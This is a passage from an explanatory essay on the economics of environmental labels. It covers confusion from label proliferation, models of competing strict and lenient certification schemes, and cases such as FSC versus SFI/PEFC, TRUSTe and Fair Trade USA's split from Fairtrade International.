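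This goes too far for generic claims and labels. A furniture maker that wants to call its tables "eco-friendly" can apply for the EU Ecolabel, and a coffee company can join an audited scheme. These routes don't suit everyone. The EU Ecolabel does not cover food, for example, and certifying a whole product is an expensive way to prove one small improvement.

The criticism is stronger for specific claims. Since the 2005 directive, companies have had to be able to show authorities evidence for their factual claims, but for many claims there is no agreed method for judging that evidence. For example, the organic farmer could truthfully advertise that their field leaks 15% less nitrogen per hectare than the conventional neighbour's, and the neighbour could truthfully advertise about 6% less per kilo of food. Both would have evidence, but a shopper who read both claims wouldn't know which farm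 to prefer. An agreed method would have to specify which comparison to use, or require both.

The 80 claims that failed the legal experts' review give a rough idea of what the missing law might have changed. Twelve failed only because they were unclear, and their sellers could fix them by rewriting a sentence. Thirteen failed only because the evidence was insufficient, so an agreed method and a verifier might have helped these sellers most. Another 31 were unclear, inaccurate and unsupported, and their sellers need to stop making them rather than find a better way to prove them.

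Advance verification would also have cost money, and a small producer might have found it cheaper to say nothing. The present rules can also keep producers quiet, since a cautious company may drop a true claim that it isn't sure it could defend in court. If the green coffee grower does that, she still pays 12 to produce each packet but sells it for 10, as she would if she advertised it and nobody believed her.

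## Label proliferation and buyers' confusion

Buyers could misjudge products even if every label were accurate. For example, one coffee grower may keep a few shade trees while another maintains something close to a forest, and both may sell their coffee under green labels from schemes with different standards. A shopper who doesn't know which standard is harder to meet can't tell from the labels which farm has more trees.

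### How many labels there are

The usual count of eco-labels comes from Ecolabel Index, an online directory run by the company Big Room. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) report in *Label Confusion* that the directory tracked 363 schemes around 2010, when it was called ecolabelling.org. Non-governmental organisations ran 209 of them, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit firms 42. More than 100 labels covered food, more than 40 textiles and more than 30 forest products.

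The Ecolabel Index directory had 457 labels in May 2020 (Price 2020, *Ecolabel Index*) and 456 in August 2026 (Ecolabel Index, *All ecolabels*). Growth seems to have stopped, though the directory may just be slow to add and remove entries. Its entry for Blue Flag, a label for beaches and marinas, still gives figures for 2006. The OECD's *A characterisation of environmental labelling and information schemes* uses a broader definition and counts 544 schemes introduced between 1970 and 2012. Their number grew fastest in the late 1990s and between 2007 and 2010, and growth may have slowed since.

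No shopper faces all 456 labels. Many are national organic marks, and others cover things like lead batteries or tourism businesses in the Galápagos. The OECD also cautions that not every type of product has many competing labels in every country. But a few labels on one shelf are enough to confuse buyers.

### Judging the product and the standard together

Harbaugh and colleagues model a buyer who trusts labels but doesn't know how strict they are. Each product's environmental quality and the label's standard are numbers between 0 and 1, and a product can carry the label if its quality meets the standard. Only the producer knows these numbers. In the simplest case, the buyer thinks every value of each is equally likely.

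Before a buyer sees whether a product has a label, her best guess of its quality is 0.5. If she knows that the standard is 0.6, a label means that quality is between 0.6 and 1, so she guesses 0.8. Without a label, she guesses 0.3.

A buyer who doesn't know the standard can't tell whether a labelled product is an excellent one that passed a hard test or a mediocre one that passed an easy test. A label still raises her estimate of the product's quality to 2/3, because better products pass more of the possible tests. If the product has no label, her estimate falls to 1/3. But a label also lowers her estimate of how demanding the standard is, from 1/2 to 1/3, because products pass easy tests more often than hard ones.

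Harbaugh and colleagues measure how much the label helps the buyer by how far it reduces her error, which is the squared difference between her guess and the true quality, averaged over all products. With no label, this error is 1/12. A label with a known standard reduces it to 1/24, and a label with an unknown standard only to 1/18, so a buyer who doesn't know the standard loses a third of the improvement.

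The 1/24 comes from splitting the products into two groups. If the standard is *s*, the products below it cover a range of width *s* and those above it a range of width 1 − *s*. The squared error within an evenly spread group is its width squared, divided by 12. Weighting each group by its size gives (*s*³ + (1 − *s*)³)/12, which averages 1/24 over all values of *s*. When the standard is unknown, a product of quality *q* passes with probability *q*, so labelled products cluster towards the top of the scale and unlabelled ones towards the bottom. The squared error within each group is then 1/18.

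These are averages. When a known standard is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87, nearly all products fall on the same side of it, so the buyer's error is larger than with an unknown standard.

### Why a bad reputation spoils a label

Buyers usually already have some opinion of a producer. If a large SUV carries a low-emission label, they may conclude that the label is easy to get rather than that the car is clean. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he didn't want to join any club that would have him as a member.

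The next table applies their model to three producers with different reputations. Before seeing a label, buyers estimate its standard at 0.5. The "standard known" column averages over all possible standards, including high ones that a poor producer would rarely meet.

| Quality buyers expect before seeing a label | With a label, standard known | With a label, standard unknown | Buyers' new estimate of the unknown standard |
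|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

A label with a known standard raises buyers' opinion of the worst-regarded producer by 0.45 on average, but a label with an unknown standard raises it by only 0.08. When the standard is unknown, buyers mostly revise their opinion of the label rather than of the producer. The label therefore does little to help that producer prove it has cleaned up its factories, even if it has, although this is where a label should be most useful.

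A respected producer gains little from a label, whether or not buyers know the standard behind it. If they don't know the standard, the producer also loses little by going without the label, because buyers assume that any test such a producer failed must have been hard.

### What happens as labels multiply

Now suppose there are several labels, each producer displays the toughest one it can get, and buyers don't know how strict any of them is. A buyer who sees a label learns only that the product met the easiest standard on the market, and the more labels there are, the easier that standard is likely to be.

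In the table below, quality and standards are again equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and every product that qualifies for a label has one. The last two columns show how much of the original squared error of 1/12 the labels remove.

| Labels on the market | Products that qualify for at least one | Estimated quality with a label | Estimated quality without | Error removed, standards unknown | Error removed, standards known |
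|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 33% | 86% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 21% | 96% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.52 | 0.03 | 9% | 99% |

In this example, a second label helps buyers slightly, and only with five or more do they learn less than they would if there were just one. With 30, roughly the number for forest products in 2010, they learn almost nothing from a label. Harbaugh and colleagues prove that the information falls to zero as the number of labels grows.

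Producers may keep paying for labels even when the labels tell buyers very little. With 30 labels on the market, buyers who expect to see one will rate an unlabelled product at 0.03 and a labelled one at 0.52, so a producer would pay a lot for a label. If buyers don't expect labels, they rate an unlabelled product at 0.5, and a label adds only 0.02. Both situations can last, with nearly all producers buying labels in the first and none in the second.

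Buyers can find it hard to tell why a product lacks a label. When no major laundry detergent carried the EU's flower label, now called the EU Ecolabel, shoppers could have inferred that its standard was very strict. Harbaugh and colleagues think the label was more likely missing because nobody expected detergents to have it.

### Copying a respected rival

Shoppers might try to judge how strict a label is by which companies use it, but companies can exploit this. Suppose a respected firm and a disreputable one could each get either of two labels. If they display different labels, buyers guess that the respected firm met the harder standard. If they display the same label, buyers suspect it is the easier one, which lowers their opinion of the respected firm but raises their opinion of the disreputable one.

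The disreputable firm therefore wants the same label as its rival, while the respected firm wants a different one. Both meet the standard of whatever label they show. But a firm may choose a less strict label than it qualifies for because more reputable firms use it, and buyers who look at which firms use which labels can then draw the wrong conclusions.

This also gives a new certification scheme a reason to recruit admired companies first. In a 2010 draft of their paper, Harbaugh and colleagues quote the hope, expressed in an EU report on detergents, that one multinational's application for the flower label would have a "snowball effect". But admired companies may need persuading, because less admired ones can follow them and share the benefit.

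### When more labels help

The argument assumes that labels are truthful and pass-or-fail, and that each product displays only one. It also assumes that certification costs the same however strict the standard is, and that producers don't improve their products to qualify. Most importantly, it assumes that buyers don't know how strict each label is, or even which of two labels is stricter, but draw correct statistical conclusions from what they see.

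If buyers know the standards, by contrast, each extra label helps, because it divides the products into narrower bands (last column of the table). With ten known standards, a label removes 96% of the error.

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study sellers who choose among certifiers whose toughness users know. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users or lets the seller charge more. If the choice of certifiers is limited, the seller may have to make more concessions to users than she would like. Harbaugh and colleagues agree that in models of this kind, having several standards lets firms show more about their quality. (Whether firms then drift towards the lenient certifiers is a separate question.)

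The two results apply to different buyers. A roaster who buys coffee by the tonne can take the time to read the standards, and Harbaugh and colleagues say their model suits consumer goods better than raw materials. For a shopper buying one packet, it matters how much she already knows.

### What shoppers think labels mean

Shoppers often recognise a label without knowing what it requires. Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018), in *But What Does it Mean?*, cite a 1995 Dutch study that tested people on labels they had recognised. Between 9% and 91% of them had an adequate understanding, depending on the label, so an average across eco-labels would mean little.

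Buyers can misunderstand even a famous label. In a 2014 American survey, 74% of respondents thought that "organic" meant a product had no artificial ingredients, although organic rules allow some. In the same survey, 55% thought that organic meat came from animals that had spent time outdoors. Heyes and colleagues call this untrue as well, which is too harsh, since organic rules require access to the outdoors, although a particular animal may never go out. A shopper could hardly guess such details from a logo.

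Buyers can't always tell from a label's name or design what it covers or who controls it. The labels of the Forest Stewardship Council and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative look similar, but an environmental NGO controls the first and an industry-backed NGO controls the second. Coffee must already be certified organic to carry the Bird Friendly label, though the name doesn't suggest this.

Most of these mistakes, like the belief that organic food is healthier, make the label seem better than it is. A systematic review on how environmental sustainability and social responsibility food labels influence shoppers reports that in one study people valued organic labels more than carbon dioxide labels. Carbon labels, by contrast, are too precise. *Consumer Interaction with Sustainability Labelling on Food Products* reports that consumers generally understand a carbon figure poorly on its own,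 and that too much information leads some to ignore the label.

In the study *Coping with greenwashed ads*, confusion made young Australians less willing to pay more for certified products when environmental norms weren't on their minds, but more willing when they were.

This suggests that real shoppers are less suspicious than the buyers in the Groucho model. They probably do learn little from an unfamiliar label, as in the model, but they seem more likely to give it the benefit of the doubt than to infer that its standard must be easy to meet.

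### Treating unequal labels as equal

The economist Dorothée Brécard has modelled a kind of confusion in which buyers can tell two labels apart but assume that both are equally strict, according to Heyes and colleagues.

When buyers confuse two honest labels, the producer with the more lenient label can gain at the other's expense. In the coffee example, a packet with the strict label costs 13 to produce and is worth 15 to a buyer who understands the label. Suppose a packet with a lenient label costs 11 and is worth 12 to the same buyer. Buyers who think the two labels are equally good might value both packets at 13.50. If each packet sells for what buyers think it is worth, their confusion reduces the strict producer's profit from 2 to 0.50 and raises the lenient producer's from 1 to 2.50.

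In Brécard's model, too, the firm with the greenest product loses sales and profit, sometimes so much that it leaves the market, and the firm with the middling product gains. The environment doesn't necessarily suffer. If buyers think highly of both labels, enough of them may switch from unlabelled goods to the middling product to outweigh the lost sales of the greenest one. In that case, correcting the buyers' mistake could harm the environment.

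Heyes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, buyers can make an effort to find out which label is stricter, and each buyer who does so affects the prices firms charge. In some plausible cases, making this information easier to get increases total environmental damage. Both results are theoretical and depend on how prices respond, so they are a reason to test information campaigns rather than abandon them.

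### Why campaign groups add narrow labels

More than half of the schemes in the 2010 count belonged to NGOs, which compete with one another for companies to adopt their labels. Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, study how this competition affects the range of issues that a label covers. Their examples are the Smithsonian's bird-friendly label and the Wildlife Friendly Enterprise Network's label, which covers wildlife in general, including birds.

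In one model, an established NGO may deliberately narrow its label to keep a competitor out. This may work because a broad label requires a lot from producers, which leaves room for a rival whose label covers, say, only birds. The established NGO can close that gap by narrowing its own label first. Society is worse off because the narrow label omits issues that a broad one would have covered. If the competitor enters anyway, the resulting mix of labels is still poor.

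*Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* presents another model, in which competing NGOs raise their standards when their number is fixed, but new entrants push standards down. In many settings, companies adopt too many labels, and each is too strict. So shoppers can face a confusing number of labels even when every group behind them sincerely wants to protect something.

### Merging, publicising and grading

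Merging labels is the most direct remedy. Harbaugh and colleagues report in their draft that when Canada began enforcing a single definition of "organic", a spokesperson for the Organic Trade Association called it "a consumer's dream". A merger is easiest when the labels already cover the same thing. Merging an organic label with a fair-trade label would mean either dropping requirements or making every farmer meet both sets.

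Even labels with the same subject may measure it differently. Researchers at Aarhus University compared 31 European food ecolabels and found that they differed in the unit of food assessed, the stages of production included and the types of environmental impact counted, according to Packaging Insights' *Standardization of European food ecolabels can prevent consumer confusion, study finds*. The schemes would have to agree on a method before they could set a common standard.

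A cheaper option is to keep the schemes separate but give their labels a common design, or to add one overall "meta label". Torma (2023), in *Can a meta sustainability label facilitate more sustainable consumer choices*, tested both in a choice experiment with over 1,000 people in the United States and Germany. The American participants responded better to the common design than to the usual logos, but adding the meta label weakened the effect. In Germany, both helped with some groups of consumers. The experiment measured which products people chose, but a design that attracts buyers could still mislead them. If a strict and a lenient scheme adopt matching logos, shoppers have even more reason to think the two are equally demanding.

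Publicising one label can reduce confusion even if the others remain. If buyers expect every producer who qualifies for that label to display it, they can discount products with other labels, which have probably failed to qualify for it. Harbaugh and colleagues show that this restores the information lost to proliferation, even if buyers never learn the label's exact standard. The well-known label doesn't have to be the strictest, and Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that an NGO might do better to accept a less demanding label that has a good chance of becoming the one everybody looks for.

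Shoppers can also judge how hard such a label is to get from how common it is. If nine out of ten products have it, it can't be very hard to get. But this works only within one type of product. The 2010 draft cites a report that 89% of televisions but only 11% of light fixtures qualified for Energy Star, the US government's energy-saving label. A shopper who concluded from televisions that the label was easy to get would have badly underrated it on a lamp.

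The EU Ecolabel is meant to be one public label for many kinds of product. Agence Europe (2026), in *European Commission delighted EU Ecolabel spreading rapidly by 2026*, reports that 116,692 products and services carried it in March 2026, 7% more than six months earlier. But 27% of its licences were for tourist accommodation, and it doesn't cover food, which has the most labels.

Grading can reduce confusion about strictness, because buyers who know that gold is harder to get than silver don't need to know the exact requirements for each. Letter grades seem to be easy to use. In a Dutch study of 1,201 people, described in Ingredients Network's *Eco-Score labels improve consumer identification*, participants identified the more sustainable food 72% of the time when products had an environmental grade, more often than without one. Single letters worked slightly better than traffic lights.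 But participants were confused when a food had an A for nutrition and an E for the environment.

Producers have less reason to like grades, because a silver award also shows buyers that the product didn't get gold. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) analyses how this stigma affects sellers' choices. Producers who expect a D will stay out of a voluntary scheme or leave the grade off the packet, and shoppers will again have to guess what a missing label means. A compulsory scheme, like the EU's stamps on eggs, avoids this because producers have to show a bad grade too.

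## Competition from lenient labels

A strict label can lose producers even when every shopper knows what it requires. If an industry body launches an easier label, some producers who would have met the strict standard adopt the easier one instead. Others, who never found the strict standard worth the cost, adopt a label for the first time. Whether the easier label does harm depends on how many producers are in each group and how much they change their practices.

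Rival labels are hard to keep out. A very demanding standard attracts only a few firms, and one that most firms can meet may achieve little, so whichever the first label's founders choose, someone else can try the other.

### A strict label and an easy one

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, model an industry in which every firm can reduce the environmental damage it does, but at different costs. Improving by an amount *s* costs a firm θ × *s*, where θ is its cost per unit of improvement. Buyers pay a premium *p*(*s*), which rises with *s* at a decreasing rate. They see only the label, so a firm has no reason to do more than the standard requires, and without a label no firm improves. A firm takes a label if the premium exceeds its cost of meeting the standard.

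Both labels are honest, and buyers understand them perfectly. The strict label belongs to a campaign group that wants the largest total improvement, and the lenient one belongs to an industry body that wants the largest total profit. In the main example, the premium is ln(1 + *s*), and firms' costs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1.

Suppose first that the campaign group has the market to itself. Firms with costs below ln(1 + *s*)/*s* join, so the share that joins is that number minus 0.1. Multiplying the share by the standard gives the total improvement, averaged over all firms in the industry:

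*s* × (ln(1 + *s*)/*s* − 0.1) = ln(1 + *s*) − 0.1*s*

This is largest when 1/(1 + *s*) equals 0.1, so the campaign group sets a standard of 9. The premium is then 2.30, and 15.6% of firms join.

An industry body on its own would choose a standard of 2.16. It raises the standard only until the extra premium no longer covers the extra cost to the average firm in its scheme. The campaign group sets a much higher standard because it accepts lower profits for firms, and will lose some firms as long as those that remain make up for the loss.

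When both labels exist, the firms with the lowest costs choose the strict one. The firms left in the industry scheme therefore have a higher average cost, 0.40 instead of 0.32, and the industry body lowers its standard to 1.53. (The paper's summary table gives 1.629, but the premium listed beside it corresponds to 1.529.) The campaign group keeps its standard at 9 and loses almost half its firms.

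| Labels on offer | Strict standard | Firms with strict label | Easy standard | Firms with easy label | Total improvement | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict only | 9 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Easy only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Both | 9 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 | 0.22 |

The total improvement is the same with or without the easy label.

### Why the losses and gains cancel

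A firm with a cost of 0.2 earns 0.50 from the strict label (2.30 − 1.80) and 0.62 from the easy one (0.93 − 0.31), so it switches. A firm with a cost of 0.5 would lose 2.20 with the strict label but earns 0.16 with the easy one, so it gets a label for the first time. About 7% of all firms switch, which cuts their improvement from 9 to 1.53, and about 35% join for the first time, which raises theirs from zero to 1.53. Averaged over all firms, the loss and the gain are both 0.54.

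This holds however easy the second label is. Call its standard *e*. Let *a* be the cost at which a firm earns the same from either label, and *b* the cost at which it earns the same from the easy label as from none. Total improvement is then

9 × (*a* − 0.1) + *e* × (*b* − *a*) = *a* × (9 − *e*) + *b* × *e* − 9 × 0.1

The first term on the right equals *p*(9) − *p*(*e*) by the definition of *a*, and the second equals *p*(*e*) − *p*(0) by the definition of *b*. The easy label's premium, *p*(*e*), cancels, which leaves *p*(9) − *p*(0) − 9 × 0.1, or about 1.40.

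When the easy label arrives, firms' total profit doubles and buyers pay about 63% more in premiums for the same total improvement, part of which now comes from firms that find improvement expensive. An industry body therefore has a good reason to launch its own label, whatever the effect on the environment. It also has no reason to oppose the strict label, since Fischer and Lyon prove that industry profits are higher with both labels than with the industry's alone.

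### When the easy label does harm

The exact balance depends on costs being evenly spread. When they cluster, an easy label can do harm or good.

If most firms can improve cheaply, a strict label on its own would attract most of the industry, and a lenient rival mainly lets those firms do less. If most firms have high costs, a campaign group running the only label has to choose between a demanding standard with hardly any members and a diluted one. Adding a lenient label can then bring in the high-cost firms while the strict standard stays high. In simulations with closely bunched costs, competition did harm when most firms had low costs and good when most had high costs. It also did harm when costs bunched symmetrically in the middle of the range.

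The effect of a rival label also depends on buyers' preferences. In one simulation with costs clustered in the middle of the range, buyers paid most of the premium for the first small improvements. When the rival appeared, the strict label's share fell from 80% of firms to 20%, the campaign group relaxed its standard, and total improvement dropped sharply. When the premium instead kept growing with larger improvements, the strict label's share fell from 16% to 5%, but the campaign group tightened its standard and total improvement rose.

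In all the simulations, competition led the industry body to lower its standard, and more firms ended up with a label. Whenever the campaign group also lowered its standard, total improvement fell.

Fischer and Lyon suggest that a lenient label is more likely to help early on, when only a few specialist firms can improve cheaply. Once most of the industry has learned how, merging the labels may help more. This is a conjecture from the model, and testing it would require data on firms' costs that hardly anyone has. The model also leaves out campaigns against the lenient label and buyers who mistake it for the strict one.

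### The FSC and its industry rivals

Timber is the best-known real case. Governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Earth Summit in Rio in 1992, and a coalition including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) the following year. In 1994 the American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. Several NGOs attacked SFI in 2005 as a "historic greenwashing effort", in an advertisement that filled a page of the *New York Times*.

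SFI kept growing after the advertisement. According to SFI, the area certified to its standard rose from 0.28 million hectares at the end of 1998 to 62 million hectares ten years later. SFI now belongs to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella organisation that endorses national schemes. PEFC (2025) puts its total area at 296 million hectares in December 2025, almost half of it under SFI. The FSC had 171 million hectares, 7.4% more than a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

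Around 2012, PEFC had 232 million certified hectares and the FSC had 143 million, so both have grown and their ratio has barely changed. Politics has affected the FSC's total at least as much as competition. Depoorter and Marx (2022) report in *Seeing the trees for the forest* that the FSC had 226 million hectares in mid-2021 and that Russia supplied much of the recent growth. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FSC halted trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus.

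Unlike the firms in the model, a forest owner can have both labels. PEFC's *Facts and figures* reports the two organisations' joint estimate that about 63 million hectares had both in mid-2023. That is more than a third of the FSC's current certified area, so many owners evidently don't see the two as substitutes.

In some countries, forest managers have clearly moved from the FSC to PEFC, a competing label. Depoorter and Marx found that the FSC's certified area in South Korea fell from almost 400,000 hectares to 36,000 in 2018 and 2019, when six of its eight certified forest managers left. Most were public agencies that moved to PEFC, which had just entered the country. In China, the FSC's area fell from 3.4 million hectares to about 1 million after 2014, while PEFC arrived and certified about 6 million. The Chinese owners who left the FSC may have switched to PEFC, but the records don't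 prove it.

A lenient label that is established first does not necessarily keep out a stricter one. In Finland, PEFC, the more lenient label, covered nearly all forests in the early 2000s, when the FSC was almost absent. By 2019 the FSC covered 7%, mostly in forests that also kept PEFC. In Chile the FSC started far behind PEFC but overtook it, and about 70% of FSC-certified forests there had both labels.

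### Did the lenient standard rise?

SFI has tightened its rules several times. KSL's *Timber group updates green label forestry standards* describes one revision, made after a regular five-year review, that covered clearing large areas of forest, damaging wetlands and using pesticides. A pro-FSC op-ed in BuildingGreen's *Not All Forest Certification Programs Measure Up* credits the FSC with driving important improvements in other schemes, but says they are still not equivalent to it.

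The most careful evidence comes from *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, which compares the written requirements of the two American programmes over time. Both became more prescriptive, leaving companies less discretion, but the FSC changed more. The requirements it added were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's additions may have benefited them. The gap between the two therefore widened by more than a count of new rules would show.

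SFI's tightening is consistent with Fischer and Lyon's model, which predicts that an industry standard will be lower than it would have been without a strict rival. The standard can still rise over the years as costs fall or buyers become more demanding. The comparison is somewhat artificial for timber, because the trade body launched SFI only after the FSC existed, and without the FSC there might have been no industry label.

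The two organisations can look similar in their formal structure. SFI (2023) notes in its own comparison that both have boards representing environmental, economic and social interests, and that both require audits by accredited outside certifiers. The campaign group ForestEthics compared audits in Canadian forests and concluded that SFI's were less rigorous and required fewer corrections, but it was campaigning against SFI and may not have been neutral. A study by the non-profit Meridian Institute is harder to dismiss, because both schemes helped pay for it, along with the retailer Home Depot. It concluded that SFI might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative Certification*. The study predates most of SFI's revisions,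 but the environmental group Sierra Club still judged the FSC superior after the update that took effect in January 2022, in *The FSC US Certification Standards* (2022).

### Competition inside a strict label

Forest owners can also look for leniency within the FSC, because they choose which approved certifier audits them. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, studied this using more than 6,000 yearly records of forests in the Americas and large parts of Asia, along with a survey of certifiers' fees.

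In comparable forests, the most lenient certifier reported about a third as many violations as the most rigorous one. On average, forest managers would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of a typical fee, for a certifier that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. This premium makes sense because owners must correct any violations the certifier reports.

The FSC could suspend lenient certifiers, but participation in the scheme is voluntary. Isman estimates that suspending the most lenient one would cut participation by almost 6% but still improve compliance by 2.5% across all the forests in the study, including those that dropped out. In the simulations, raising the minimum level of rigour by up to about 250% improved overall compliance, but beyond that the harm from owners leaving outweighed the gains among those who stayed. These estimates depend on a statistical model, since nobody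 observed the true number of violations.

A change in the FSC's own rules had a similar effect. In 2014 it moved to require certified forests to preserve at least 80% of their "intact forest landscapes", large areas that logging and roads have not broken up. Isman and her co-authors found that Russian logging concessions with such landscapes then became less likely to get or keep FSC certification than those without. Certified forests showed signs of preserving more of their intact landscapes after the change, but the researchers found no drop in tree cover loss within them, so they could not explain the improvement.

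### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

In Fischer and Lyon's model, every firm that carries a lenient label has made some improvement to earn it. But when a certifier hardly checks, its label can be worse than useless, because well-known, trusted shops gain little from a label and the sellers who most need one are often those with the most to hide.

The economist Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier in the United States, sold seals to sites that had a privacy policy and promised to follow it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman matched TRUSTe's list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, an automated website-testing service. SiteAdvisor downloaded programs from sites to check for spyware, and gave each site a fresh email address to see how much spam followed.

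About 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the tested sites without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The rates differed because untrustworthy sites were more likely to apply for the seal, and TRUSTe's checks did too little to keep them out.

The gap could also arise because simple hobby sites rarely want a seal and have few ways to cheat anyone. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, and the gap remained. Sites with another seal, BBBOnLine, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In fairness to TRUSTe, it certified privacy policies, not freedom from spam, though visitors probably didn't draw that distinction. Its privacy checks later proved weak too. In 2014 the US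 Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

Most of TRUSTe's sites were still fine, about 95% of them. The seal failed because 97.5% of the others were fine too.

### When Fair Trade USA left

In fair trade, the established label relaxed its rules. Fair Trade USA, formerly TransFair USA, was the American member of Fairtrade International, which sets the standards behind the Fairtrade mark. On 15 September 2011 the two organisations announced that Fair Trade USA would leave at the end of the year, according to Common Dreams (2011).

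Fairtrade International and Fair Trade USA disagreed mainly about who could sell fair-trade coffee. Fairtrade International certified large estates that grew tea or bananas, but for coffee it accepted only cooperatives of small farmers. Fair Trade USA wanted to include coffee plantations and small farmers outside cooperatives through a programme called "Fair Trade for All", which it expected would double its impact by 2015. The two had also argued over products with several ingredients. TriplePundit's *US fairtrade body opts for volume over standards* reports a proposal to cut the minimum share of fair-trade ingredients from about 20% to 10%.

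Growers' organisations objected at once. World Tea News' *Fair Trade USA Splits with FLO* quotes one of them, Red Café, calling the certification of big plantations "contrary to the founding principles of fair trade". The producers' networks also complained that nobody had consulted them. Large farms can usually grow coffee more cheaply than small ones, so the cooperatives feared that buyers would turn to plantations once both had the same label.

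They had reason to worry, because certified coffee was already hard to sell on fair-trade terms, as the Guatemalan association's records show, and certifying plantations would add to the supply. Fair Trade USA was betting that demand would grow too, since large companies could buy more if more farms qualified.

Its defenders also argued that the rules should be consistent across crops. One told World Tea News there was no justification for "allowing estate workers in tea and excluding them in coffee". Evidence from Costa Rica gives this some support. Certification there raised farm owners' incomes but had no detectable effect on pickers', so a rule that admits only cooperatives of farm owners may do little for the people they hire. This evidence doesn't prove that certifying a plantation would raise its workers' pay.

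Jaffee and Howard (2016), in *Who's the fairest of them all?*, argue that the case contradicts the usual account, in which newcomers compete with an established standard by setting more lenient rules. After the split, some of Fair Trade USA's competitors in the American market had stricter rules than it did. One was the Small Producers' Symbol, a label that small farmers' organisations own and that excludes plantations. Strict labels can therefore enter the market when an established one becomes more lenient, if enough buyers care about the difference.

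The dispute also shows a limit of Fischer and Lyon's model, which ranks every label on a single scale. Fairtrade International was stricter about who could join, but the two sides disagreed about whom fair trade was for, so which label counts as lenient depends partly on whether a buyer mainly wants to help small farmers or hired workers.

### Gold and bronze

A campaign group could try to serve both kinds of firm itself by offering more than one level of certification. LEED, an American scheme for buildings, awards Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings. It also has a rival, Green Globes, which a coalition of industry groups promoted because LEED restricted certain plastics and forest products.

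When a label has a lower, bronze tier, a firm that could earn gold may find it more profitable to settle for bronze. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, model an industry with only two kinds of firm, low-cost and high-cost. They find that for every unit the campaign group raises its bronze standard, it must lower the gold standard by one unit to keep the low-cost firms from switching to bronze.

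Suppose low-cost firms would accept a standard of 8 if it were the only one. If a bronze tier of 2 is added, they would accept a gold standard no higher than 6. In an industry with four low-cost and six high-cost firms, the bronze tier raises total improvement from 32 (4 × 8) to 36 (4 × 6 + 6 × 2). With six low-cost and four high-cost firms, it lowers the total from 48 to 44. The bronze tier thus helps only if the firms it brings in outnumber those whose standard it weakens. If the two kinds of firm have similar costs, a single standard that both can meet may do better than either option.

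Competition makes tiers less useful. When the campaign group and the industry body each offer two tiers, their labels end up identical, set at the levels that earn each kind of firm the most profit. If the campaign group asked more of the low-cost firms, those firms would take the industry's gold label instead. Total improvement is always lower than if the campaign group were the only labeller. Its presence still helps, because an industry body on its own would weaken the bronze tier to protect the price of gold-label products.

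Both sides could do better by cooperating. A harder gold standard and an easier bronze one could raise profits without reducing total improvement. Most competing labels are still pass or fail, contrary to the model's prediction. Fischer and Lyon suggest that in some industries costs may vary too little to justify several tiers.

### Does a lenient label reach producers that a strict one can't?

The main defence of lenient labels is that they reach producers who would never have joined a strict scheme. In the evenly spread example, these producers were 35% of all firms. Forest owners in Austria and France seem to be in this position. Small private owners hold about three-quarters of the forest in each country. Depoorter and Marx report that PEFC certified 83% of Austria's forests and 30% of France's, while the FSC certified almost none of Austria's and 0.2% of France's. A family with a few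 hectares of woodland may be unable to afford the paperwork for a strict standard, since it has little timber to spread the cost over.

The defence is weaker for poor countries, where certification might be expected to have the most to improve. In 2019 the FSC covered more than 10% of forests in high-income countries and 0.02% in low-income ones. In Kenya, Madagascar, Morocco and Zimbabwe, forest managers apparently lost their FSC certificates for not fixing serious violations, possibly because of the cost. An easier label could in principle have certified them instead, but PEFC has never operated in any of the four countries. It also did not operate in several heavily forested countries where the FSC was absent, such as Angola, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In December 2025 Europe and North America had 82% of PEFC's certified area, and Africa had 2%.

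Strict schemes can also make joining easier without relaxing the standard much. The FSC has a category for small or lightly logged forests, which had 606 certificates in 2025, 21% more than a year earlier.

Critics reply that reaching more producers doesn't help if the producers change nothing. Firms in Fischer and Lyon's model start from zero, so every labelled firm has improved by at least the amount the label requires, but a real standard may require no more than its members were already doing. The Austrian figures show how many owners PEFC certified, but not whether certification changed how they manage their forests. The same doubt applies to the FSC, since several careful studies found no effect of its certification on deforestation.

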